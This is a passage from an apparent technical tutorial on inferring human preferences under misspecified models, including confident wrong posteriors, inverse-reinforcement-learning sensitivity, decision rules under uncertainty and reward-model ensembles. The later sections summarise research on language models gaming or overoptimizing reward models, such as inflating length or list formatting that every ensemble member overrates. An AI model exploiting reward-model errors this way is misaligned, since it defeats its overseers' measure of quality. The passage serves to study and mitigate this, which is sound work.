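Restricting the parameters is one of several ways to exclude the person's true utility function from the set. The assumed choice model can also be wrong, and both errors are called misspecification. Bayes' rule still produces a posterior under misspecification, and with enough data it becomes as narrow as the posterior from a correctly specified model.

### Three errors with the same symptom

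Suppose the travel assistant is confident about what the person wants but keeps booking trips they dislike. Three different errors could be responsible.

| Error | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Resampling has removed every hypothesis near $w=0.3$ | More particles, more moves or a new draw from the prior |
| A utility family that omits something | No parameter represents comfort | A new parameter, and choices that depend on it |
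| A wrong choice model | The person often books whichever trip comes first on the list | A better model of how the person chooses |

More computation reduces only the first error, so rerunning the inference with many more particles is a useful test. If the predictions change, the original set was too small. If they stay the same, the cause is probably one of the other two errors, although a larger set can miss the same hypotheses.

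Suppose the assistant's choice model is wrong. A person with $w=0.3$ chooses the coach with probability 0.119 when they compare it properly with the fast train. But half the time they book the first trip on the list without reading further, and the first trip is always the coach. Overall, they book the coach 56% of the time, which is the rate the assistant's model predicts for $w=0.524$. After 1,000 bookings, the posterior has a mean of about 0.524 and a standard deviation of 0.006, and using a million particles would not change this. The assistant is almost certain that the person cares slightly more about price, but they care much more about speed.

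### How a wrong posterior becomes confident

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another. Suppose one hypothesis predicts a choice with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, and the person makes that choice 70 times in 100. If the two start at even odds, the odds for the first become

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.5}\right)^{70}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.5}\right)^{30}\approx 430$$

If the person's true rate is 0.7, both hypotheses are wrong, but the data are only weak evidence of this. The first hypothesis predicts 60 choices with a standard deviation of 4.9, so 70 is about two standard deviations above the prediction. A count of at least 70 would occur about 2.5% of the time under that hypothesis.

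The Kullback-Leibler divergence explains the confidence. For a true rate $p$ and a predicted rate $q$, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Here it is 0.022 for the first hypothesis and 0.082 for the second. On average, each choice adds the difference, about 0.061, to the log odds. The log odds therefore grow in proportion to the number of choices, while the misfit, measured in standard deviations, grows only with the square root of that number.

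| Choices | Times the person makes the choice | Odds for the first hypothesis | Standard deviations from its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 430 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 140 | 190,000 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 700 | $2\times10^{26}$ | 6.5 |

The posterior converges to the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the process that generates the data, but that hypothesis may still be a poor one. The statistician Robert Berk proved the general convergence result in 1966, and *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) restates it in this form.

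Which hypothesis is closest also depends on the choices the person is offered. Suppose the person's true weights are 0.4 on cheapness, 0.2 on speed and 0.4 on comfort, and the assistant has no parameter for comfort. On routes where the fast option is the comfortable one, the person books the cheap option with probability 0.27, and the assistant infers $w=0.40$. On routes where the cheap option is the comfortable one, the probability is 0.95, and the assistant infers $w=0.80$. With an equal mixture of these routes, it infers $w=0.545$. All three estimates are wrong, because the person cares twice as much about price as about speed, which corresponds to $w=0.67$.

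An assistant that chooses which trips to offer therefore affects its own error. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) analyses this feedback. It shows that the posterior eventually concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the data, given how often the learner has taken each action. The learner's beliefs then affect its next actions, which change the data again. In some of the paper's examples, the frequency of each action never settles.

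*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) finds a similar dependence on the data in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If the true reward function is not among those the language model can represent, the result depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. Training can then reverse a preference or lower the model's average reward.

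### Inferring values and rationality together

A system that may have the wrong choice model cannot infer the right one along with the utility function from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A system observes only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

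Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner connects them. Three extreme explanations are always available:

- The person values nothing, and the planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is.
- The person values exactly the actions they take, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person values exactly the opposite, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

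Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favours the three extreme ones instead of excluding them. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A short program can apply a planner to a reward function to get the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy it produces. A short program can also build each of the three extreme explanations from the policy, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic account of someone's values and biases has to contain more information than their behaviour does, which makes it more complex.

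Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds very little complexity. The travel assistant has the same problem if it allows negative values of $\beta$, under which people tend to pick what they like least. For the coach and the fast train, $w=0.3$ with $\beta=-5$ gives the same choice probabilities as $w=0.7$ with $\beta=5$.

The argument is incomplete because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable one.

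Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions", which it cannot derive from observation. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive is one, and a fixed Boltzmann model is a much stronger one. The result doesn't rule out value learning, but more observations cannot replace these assumptions, because even an observer who already knows the person's policy perfectly needs them.

### Tolerable errors in the choice model

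If some assumptions are unavoidable, we need to know how wrong they can be and still let the learner reach the right answer. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) considers a learner with unlimited data that assumes a choice model $f$ when the true one is $g$. The learner finds a reward function $R_h$ that reproduces the observed behaviour, so $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward function. The paper calls the error tolerable if every such $R_h$ has the same best policies as $R^*$ or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order as $R^*$.

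| Assumed choice model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann choice | Any, if every action has some probability and the best actions have the highest | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

Maximum causal entropy is a related model in which behaviour balances reward against randomness. Boltzmann choice is the most robust of the three models, and that is a better reason to use it than convention. But a person who books the first trip on the list violates even its weaker condition, because they choose the coach more often than the train they prefer.

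The tolerance for a wrong $\beta$ also has a limit. A learner can normally compensate for the error by rescaling all the utilities, but the travel assistant can't, because its weights must sum to one. Suppose the person has $w=0.9$ and $\beta=2$, and the assistant assumes $\beta=5$. From coach and fast train bookings it infers $w=0.66$. It still ranks the coach above the fast train, as the theorem guarantees for the choices it has observed. Then a new trip appears, with cheapness 0.6 and speed 0.9. The assistant gives it a utility of 0.70 and the coach 0.66, so it books the new trip. The person would have preferred the coach, which has a utility of 0.90 for them, compared with 0.63 for the new trip.

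None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount rate or wrong beliefs about the effects of actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee nearly correct results, as they had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance can reach 0.5, at which the two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

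The reason is a transformation called potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. These additions cancel along any path, so they don't affect behaviour. A learner that assumes $\gamma=0.99$ therefore cannot distinguish $R$ from $R+0.99\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. If the true discount rate is 0.98, the second function contains an extra $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ that does not cancel. If $\Phi=1{,}000$ in one state, this extra term adds a bonus of 10 for entering that state.

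This is a worst case, since a prior that favours small rewards would give such a function a very low probability. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still contains the true one.

They also prove that no continuous choice model guarantees a small reward error when the observed policy is slightly wrong. This is partly because they rescale reward functions before comparing them. In a choice between the coach and the fast train, $w=0.501$ and $w=0.499$ then count as complete opposites, although mistaking one for the other would make almost no difference to the person.

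### From a small model error to a large reward error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, obtained a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result applies when actions are continuous. For any data set and any assumed choice model, the true choice model could be arbitrarily close to the assumed one, and the squared error in the reward parameters could still exceed half the largest squared distance between any two hypotheses.

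In one illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ sets whether low or high numbers earn more. The assumed model is Boltzmann choice. The true model is the same, except that when $\theta$ is below 0.001, numbers in an interval $10^{-12}$ wide around the one observed choice become a billion times as likely. If the observed number is close to 1, the assumed model implies a high $\theta$, while under the true model a $\theta$ below 0.001 is by far the best explanation. Yet the divergence between the two models is only about 0.01.

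Nobody would expect a person to behave like this, and Hong and colleagues say so. Their optimistic result excludes such cases with two assumptions. The first is that a single reward function fits the data best under the true model. The second is that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downwards in the reward parameters by at least some amount $c$, under both the true and the assumed model. The expected squared error then has a linear bound:

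$$E\left[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\right]\leq\frac{2}{c}\,E_s\left[D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true parameters, and the right-hand side is the divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities, averaged over the situations the person faces.

For coach and fast train bookings at $\beta=5$, the smallest curvature between $w=0$ and $w=1$ is about 0.66. If the true model meets this condition too, an average divergence of 0.01 limits the typical error in $w$ to about 0.17. But if speed and comfort always go together, the curvature is zero in the direction that exchanges one for the other, so there is no bound.

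Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. They simulated people who overestimate their control, care too much about the near future, or are still learning the task. They also trained one imitation policy on the combined recordings of ten human players, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model came closer to this policy, the reward error fell, with no sudden failures.

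The result is encouraging, but each test had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad, so the ambiguities that Skalse and Abate describe could hardly arise. They also object that several reward functions usually fit equally well, and that the squared distance between parameters is a poor measure of harm. For example, flipping the sign of a reward function whose parameters are all close to zero barely changes those parameters but changes every decision.

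The two sets of results are compatible, because one covers all reward functions and the other covers a family in which the data identify the answer. Together they imply that a smaller family makes the inference less sensitive to a wrong choice model but is more likely to omit something the person values.

The simulated learners in Lunar Lander also had fixed policies, each taken from one stage of training. Real people may keep improving while the system observes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods that infer people's mistakes along with their rewards assume a fixed policy.

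### Comparisons that no utility function fits

Recent work has found similar problems in the Bradley-Terry model. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers people who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. The log odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are then

$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\,(U(i)-U(j))$$

where $\beta_{ij}$ is the attention that the comparison receives and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first option. A result near 50-50 can mean that the options are equally good. It can also mean that one is much better but the difference is hard to notice.

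When a person pays more attention to some differences than to others, the inferred ranking can be wrong even if they choose the option they prefer more than half the time in every pair. Suppose the person prefers A to B and B to C, and compares each pair 100 times. They choose A over B 52 times, A over C 52 times because the difference is hard to see, and B over C 62 times because the difference is obvious. A wins 104 comparisons and B wins 110. When every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by total wins, so it puts B first. More comparisons at the same rates would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

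Xing gives an exact test for such cases. The test sums the log odds around a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Some utility function fits all the comparisons exactly if and only if this sum is zero for every cycle. In the example, the sum is about 0.49. Xing also found cyclic patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models. These patterns were larger than sampling noise could explain, so no single score per model can reproduce the votes.

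However, the votes don't show that attention is the cause, because a group of people with different tastes can produce cycles even if each person is consistent. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to such a group again selects the model closest in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Its scores need not match anyone's utility function. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in which the true comparisons favour one pair, but the best-fitting rewards give that pair the lower average.

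The cycle test also misses some defaults. If people favour a familiar train company by the same amount in every comparison, the bias cancels around each cycle and the model treats familiarity as part of the utility. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot in general separate utility, attention and defaults. Other measurements, such as response times, may help. In a separate data set of perceptual judgements, response times contained information about the size of the difference that single answers did not.

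### Checking absolute predictions

The simplest remedy is to compare the leading hypothesis with the data instead of with its rivals. Filter resets do this when they monitor the total weight before rescaling. For a hypothesis that predicts a choice with probability $q$, the check computes

$$z=\frac{k-nq}{\sqrt{nq(1-q)}}$$

where the person makes the choice $k$ times in $n$. In the example with 70 choices in 100, $z$ is 2.0. If the rate stays at 70%, an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off after about 216 choices, when the odds for the wrong hypothesis are already about 500,000 to 1. The check is therefore slow, but it does eventually find this error.

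It would never find the error in the list example, because $w=0.524$ correctly predicts that the person books the coach 56% of the time. To reveal the problem, the assistant has to vary something that its choice model treats as irrelevant. If it shuffled the list, the person would book the coach 56% of the time when the coach came first and 6% when it came second. Someone has to suspect that the order of the list matters before trying this.

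### Letting the noise parameter vary

A system can also infer $\beta$ together with the utility function, as Bobu and colleagues proposed for robots that learn from human corrections. If no hypothesis explains what the person does, the best-fitting $\beta$ is low, and the robot learns little from the correction instead of drawing a confident conclusion. Suppose the person chooses trips by comfort alone, and comfort is unrelated to price and speed. Over a varied set of trips, their choices look random to an assistant without a comfort parameter. The estimate of $\beta$ therefore falls towards zero, and the weights on $w$ stay close to the prior.

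A low $\beta$ doesn't show whether the person is careless, doesn't care about these trips, or cares about something the assistant cannot represent.

Consistent errors can even raise the estimate of $\beta$. In the example with predictions of 0.6 and 0.5, multiplying $\beta$ by 2.1 makes the first hypothesis predict the observed rate of 0.7, while the second predicts 0.5 at any $\beta$. At this best-fitting value, the odds for the first hypothesis rise from 430 to about 3,700. This increase is right if the person is more consistent than the system assumed. But if an omitted feature pushed the choices in that direction, the predictive check will no longer detect the misfit after the adjustment.

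One way to separate noise from values is to measure the noise on a task where the values are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier studies that estimate $\beta$ this way. The assistant could ask the person to find the cheapest trip on a list and count how often they succeed. But someone who reads the whole list during a test may book the first trip on an ordinary day.

### Broadening the posterior when sources conflict

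Two sources of evidence can reveal an error that neither shows alone. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones. She has four flights to choose from, which cost 1, 2, 6 and 9 dollars and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours, respectively. Her statement gives weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, which favor the fastest flight, while her past bookings give weights of −9 and −1, which favor the cheapest.

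Bayes' rule multiplies the two likelihoods. If each source is the truth plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior centres on −5 and −5. It gives the two-dollar flight a 92% probability of being the best, the six-dollar flight 8%, and the two flights that the sources recommend almost none. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a distribution that leaves all four flights possible, so that the assistant asks the user.

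Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) picks a random proportion and simulates behaviour in which that share follows the first of two reward functions and the rest follows the second. It then infers one reward function from the combined behaviour, and repeats the process to build a distribution. Following any reward function in this distribution gives an expected true reward at least as high as following the worse of the two original functions.

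In a simulated kitchen, one source favoured cake and the other toast, and both gave pasta a small positive weight. MIRD made dough, which both cake and toast need. A broader version, MIRD-IF, can take the weight for one food from the first source and the weight for another from the second. MIRD-IF left the flour alone, because Alice might want only pasta. It protects against more errors than MIRD but gets less done. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods only in this small environment.

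If both sources contain the same error, there is no conflict to detect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that their requirement to act on what both sources agree on becomes a problem when that is undesirable.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

The last remedy weakens all the evidence by the same factor:

$$P_\alpha(U\mid D)\propto P(U)\,P(D\mid U)^\alpha,\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, the odds of 430 to 1 fall to about 3.4 to 1, as if the system had seen 20 choices instead of 100. Later evidence can then more easily reverse the system's conclusion. However, learning is also five times slower when the model is correct.

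A fixed power only delays the false confidence. After 1,000 choices at the same rate, the odds are back up to about 190,000 to 1. Bervoets and colleagues confirm that an update of this kind has the same long-run limit as Bayes' rule. It also can't detect a wrong model, since the same power applies whether the model is right or wrong. In the list example, it increases the standard deviation after 1,000 bookings from 0.006 to 0.014, but the true value of 0.3 is still about 16 standard deviations away.

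Bervoets and colleagues study another cautious rule with a different limit. After each observation, the learner moves only part of the way from its old weights to the Bayesian ones, and the steps shrink over time, for example as $1/n$ after $n$ observations. They prove that the learner's predictions converge to those of the best mixture of the hypotheses instead of the best single one. Suppose two hypotheses predict a choice with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, and the true rate is 0.7. Bayes' rule settles on the hypothesis that predicts 0.5, because it has the smaller divergence from the true rate. The cautious rule approaches equal weights on the two hypotheses, so its prediction approaches 0.7.

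The mixture helps only if the true probability lies between the hypotheses' predictions. If they predict 0.5 and 0.6 and the truth is higher than both, the best mixture puts all its weight on 0.6. Even when the mixture predicts correctly, its weights may be wrong as beliefs about the person's values. In the list example, the rule could reach a prediction of 56% by mixing hypotheses above and below $w=0.524$, but no one could tell from that prediction that the person was booking from the top of the list.

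## Acting on a small set of hypotheses

A set of hypotheses can predict a person's choices well and still lead to bad decisions. Leaving out hypotheses with 1% of the posterior probability changes any predicted probability by at most one percentage point, but it can change the expected utility of an action by any amount. A system that searches for the best action also tends to pick actions whose value its hypotheses overestimate.

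### Rare hypotheses with high stakes

Suppose an action is worth +1 under hypotheses with 99% of the posterior probability and −1,000 under the remaining 1%. For the travel assistant, this could be a flight for someone who might have a medical condition that makes flying dangerous. The expected utility is

$$0.99\times1+0.01\times(-1000)=-9.01$$

so the assistant should not book the flight if doing nothing is worth 0.

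If the assistant represents the posterior by 200 independent draws, the probability that none of them comes from the dangerous 1% is $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13. In that case the flight seems to be worth +1, and the assistant books it. One draw from the dangerous hypotheses would have lowered the estimate to about −4. The assistant would need about 460 draws to reduce the chance of missing them to 1%. Threshold pruning can make the same error on every run.

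The problem gets worse if the loss is rarer and larger. With a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a loss of 100,000, the expected utility is still about −9, but 200 draws miss the loss 98% of the time.

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. The flight breaks even at a loss of 99, but we can learn little about the size of such a loss from ordinary choices. At $\beta=5$, the person would choose an option that is worse by 10 with a probability of about $10^{-22}$, so in practice they would avoid it whether the loss is 10 or 1,000. The decision about the flight then depends mostly on the prior. Choices between risks would be more informative, such as how much the person would give up to avoid a small chance of the loss.

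### Sampling more where the stakes are high

One remedy is to draw hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability times the stakes:

$$q(U)\propto P(U\mid D)\,|U(a)|$$

where $U(a)$ is the utility of the action under consideration. The system then corrects for the oversampling with the usual importance weights, $P(U\mid D)/q(U)$.

The table compares three ways to make 200 draws with exact weights. The estimate is correct on average in every row, and the standard deviation measures how much it varies from run to run.

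| Sampling distribution | Average number of dangerous draws | Standard deviation of the estimate | Typical ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 2 | 7.0 | 200 |
| Half dangerous, half other | 100 | 0.78 | 102 |
| Probability times stakes | 182 | 0.45 | 18 |

The last row gives the best estimate of this action's value, but it leaves only about 18 draws to represent 99% of the posterior, so the set is worse at predicting ordinary choices. The half-and-half split is a reasonable compromise.

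*Risk Sensitive Particle Filters* (Thrun, Langford and Verma) uses a similar idea to track states. The filter uses a model of costs when it generates particles, so it is more likely to track states that matter for the system's performance. It calculates these costs automatically by estimating the value of tracking each state.

A value learner has a harder problem because it needs to know where the high-stakes hypotheses are before it draws them. It can calculate $U(a)$ for any hypothesis it already has, but this doesn't help it find hypotheses it hasn't generated. The dangerous hypotheses also differ between actions, so a set of draws that works well for judging one flight may be poor for judging another trip.

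The method also needs a limit on how extreme a utility can be. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion and a loss of a trillion would contribute −1,000 to the expected utility, and almost all the draws would go to it. More sampling cannot settle whether to take such a hypothesis seriously, because that is partly a judgement about the prior.

### Rules for choosing an action

Even with an accurate posterior, the system needs a rule for turning it into a decision. The table shows the results of applying five rules to the flight, first with the loss of 1,000 and then with a loss of 2. Asking the person adds a loss of 0.1, and we assume for now that the person always answers correctly.

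| Rule | Value of the flight, loss of 1,000 | Decision | Value of the flight, loss of 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable hypothesis | 1 | Book | 1 | Book |
| Posterior mean | −9.01 | Don't book | 0.97 | Book |
| Worst case | −1,000 | Don't book | −2 | Don't book |
| 5% quantile | 1 | Book | 1 | Book |
| Posterior mean, with the option to ask | 0.89 if it asks | Ask | 0.89 if it asks, 0.97 if not | Book |

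The worst-case rule ignores probability, so a tiny chance of a small loss is enough to stop the booking. It also becomes more pessimistic as the system adds particles, because a larger set is more likely to contain a hypothesis under which the action is bad.

The 5% quantile is the utility that the flight reaches or exceeds with at least 95% probability. It doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% of cases are. Averaging the utility over those cases takes this into account and gives −199 for the large loss and 0.4 for the small one.

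The worst-case rule and the quantile rule also depend on the zero point of each utility function, which choices do not reveal. Suppose trips A and B have utilities 5 and 4 under one hypothesis, and 0 and 2 under another. The worst case is 0 for A and 2 for B, so the worst-case rule picks B. If we add 10 to both utilities under the second hypothesis, the worst cases become 5 and 4, and the rule picks A. The posterior mean is higher for B either way, although ranking by posterior mean does depend on the relative scales of the utility functions.

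Asking is the best option in the first case because it avoids the large loss and usually keeps the gain. But if the person gives the wrong answer more than about 9% of the time, a single "yes" isn't enough to justify the booking. The system also has a reason to ask only if its set includes the dangerous hypothesis. If all 200 draws missed it, asking appears to lose 0.1 and gain nothing.

A system can't ask about everything before it acts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to learn how its owners want the walls painted before it will bake a cake. They suggest that a robot should act while it is still uncertain, but avoid steps that would prevent it from pursuing other plausible goals later. Adapting earlier work on low-impact agents, they measure the impact of action $a$ in state $s$ as

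$$\text{Impact}(s,a)=E_R\left[\max\left(Q_R(s,\varnothing)-Q_R(s,a),\,0\right)\right]$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, $Q_R$ is the long-run value under reward function $R$, and the average is over the reward distribution. The robot picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\text{Impact}(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is. It doesn't include the penalty when it plans, so it can start a plan with a large impact and stop before an irreversible step to get more information. The flight has an impact of 10, all of it from the dangerous hypotheses, so a set without them would give it an impact of zero.

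### When the mean reward contradicts the behaviour

If the system won't learn anything more, maximising expected utility is the same as acting on the posterior mean reward function, because the value of any fixed way of acting is linear in the rewards. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim show that the best behaviour under the mean reward function can differ from what the person did. They instead recommend the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the reward function at the peak of the posterior.

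Their example has five states in a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to try to move right in every state, and the expert follows it. The learner is given the three middle rewards and has to infer the other two, which it assumes lie between 0 and 1.

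Under the posterior mean, returning is the best action at the left end, even with a prior centred on the true rewards. With a uniform prior, returning is also the best action in the second state. The peak of the posterior gives the correct behaviour with either prior.

The limits on the rewards help to explain this. The left reward can be far above its true value of 0.1 but only slightly below it, while the right reward cannot be above its true value of 1. Averaging therefore tends to raise the left reward and lower the right one. If the agent stays in place when it tries to move past either end of the row, trying to move right from the left end is best only when the left reward is less than about 26% of the right one.

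Choi and Kim use a set of linear inequalities to describe the reward functions that make the expert's behaviour optimal. The average of any reward functions that satisfy these inequalities also satisfies them, so the behaviour can be suboptimal under the posterior mean only because the posterior includes reward functions under which the expert made mistakes. If the system has good reason to think the expert made no mistakes, it should use a larger $\beta$, which gives these reward functions less weight.

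They also compared acting on the peak with acting on a sampled posterior mean in grid worlds, using ten demonstrations of 50 steps. With the correct Gaussian prior, acting on the peak lost less value on all four problems for which they report both methods. The difference was large only on the smallest problem, where acting on the peak lost 0.16 and acting on the mean lost 2.21. With a uniform prior, the peak did worse on one of the four. Sampling error in the estimated mean may have affected these results. Acting on a single peak also leaves out other explanations of the same choices.

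### Search selects overestimated actions

Suppose a system scores 1,000 possible actions and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the action's true value plus an independent error, and the true values and errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average about zero over all the actions, but the chosen action is likely to have a large positive error.

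On average, the winner's score is 4.58, of which 2.29 is true value and 2.29 is error. The best of the 1,000 actions has a true value of 3.24, so the system also loses 0.95 by choosing the wrong one.

An exact posterior mean would not have this bias. In this example, it would halve every score, because half of the variance in the scores is error. The ranking would stay the same, but the system would correctly estimate the winner's value at 2.29. The bias arises when a small set of hypotheses or a wrong model gives inaccurate averages and the system treats them as exact.

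In this simple model, considering more actions increases both the true value of the chosen action and the amount by which it is overestimated. But if errors grow faster than true values as the search reaches more unusual actions, the true value of the chosen action starts to fall. This problem, called overoptimization, is common with reward models because a language model trained to earn a high score can produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

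### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble is a set of separately trained reward models. If their errors differ, averaging their scores reduces the error. For $N$ members whose errors each have variance $s^2$ and whose correlation is $r$ for every pair, the error of the mean has variance

$$v=s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

Averaging reduces the part of the error that differs between members but leaves the shared part unchanged. With $r=0.5$, averaging five members leaves 60% of the original variance, and adding more members cannot reduce it below 50%. The table shows the effect on the search over 1,000 actions, with $s=1$.

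| Reward models | Error variance | Overestimate of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Five, $r=0.5$ | 0.6 | 1.54 | 2.56 |
| Unlimited, $r=0.5$ | 0.5 | 1.32 | 2.65 |
| Five, $r=0$ | 0.2 | 0.59 | 2.96 |

Five ensemble members with independent errors are much better than any number whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. The ensemble also reduces the overestimate more than it improves the choice.

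*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of ensembles against this problem in language models. The researchers used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judgement, first to label pairs of answers for training smaller reward models and later to score the selected answers. Each ensemble contained five of the smaller models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

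They combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They then used the combined score in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers (up to 12,500) and the system picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the system trains the language model to write high-scoring answers.

In best-of-$n$ sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles improved the final result over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, optimizing the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization, but optimizing its lowest score or penalizing variance did not.

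In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. They prevented it when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, for moving away from the language model's original behaviour. Preventing overoptimization with a single reward model required a coefficient 20 times larger, which made the final answers considerably worse.

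The variance penalty helped because maximising the mean alone led the language model towards answers that some members overrated. During training with noisy labels, the variance between members rose to about 2.5 times its initial value without the penalty, but to only about 1.2 times with it.

These conditions favoured ensembles in one respect, because the label errors were random. Real people can make the same mistake repeatedly, such as preferring a confident answer to a correct one, and every ensemble member trained on their judgements may learn it.

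### Reward models with different pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether more varied ensemble members help, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. Reward models usually start from a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. The researchers pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained each one five times as a reward model for each task, giving 25 reward models per size and task.

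The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about the answers that a search selected. When picking the best of 16 summaries or 16 assistant replies, two models with different pretraining made different choices more than half the time.

The researchers then compared ensembles of five reward models that each had different pretraining with ensembles of five that all had the same pretraining. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the summary selected by the ensemble's mean score to one from the original language model. These results are for ensembles of the largest members.

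| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The scores have an arbitrary zero point, which can differ between members and from prompt to prompt. To address this before combining the scores, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls the scores of each pair of answers towards a sum of zero.

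In reinforcement learning, varied pretraining made overoptimization rarer but did not prevent it. A separate language model that had not seen the preference data detected more overoptimization than the larger reward model did. An evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble can share the ensemble's errors and so miss them.

This is also a reason for caution about the results in *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), which proposes an alternative to ensembles that needs less compute. The method makes eight copies of some layers of a language model, trains them on preference comparisons and averages the copies into a single reward model. In most of the paper's settings, this method earned higher scores from a larger reward model than ensembles of four did, but that larger model had learned from the same preference data. The baseline was also weak, since the paper's ordinary reward model correctly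 predicted human judgements of helpfulness only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for habits that reinforcement learning had exaggerated, and found several that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

- About half of the assistant's replies became lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data.
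- Summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original text. The human judges had only a slight preference for longer summaries.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes mistakes easier to avoid.

The members all learned similar associations from the data and extended them in the same way to answers far outside it. The heads in HyRe could share such errors too.

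Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't reveal this problem. With equal error variances and no consistent differences in how generously the members score a prompt, the expected variance between members is

$$s^2\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,(1-r)$$

The disagreement and the error variance of the mean, $v$, add up to exactly $s^2$. With $r=0.5$ and five members, the disagreement is $0.4s^2$ and $v$ is $0.6s^2$. As $r$ approaches 1, the disagreement approaches zero and $v$ approaches $s^2$.

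They also prove that the scores alone cannot identify a shared error. Suppose every member mistakenly gives long answers two extra points. The scores would be the same if people really valued long answers that much more. No calculation on the scores can distinguish these cases, so the system needs outside evidence about the answers.

For a search over $n$ answers, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overestimate due to errors that vary between answers is at most

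$$\sqrt{2v\ln n}$$

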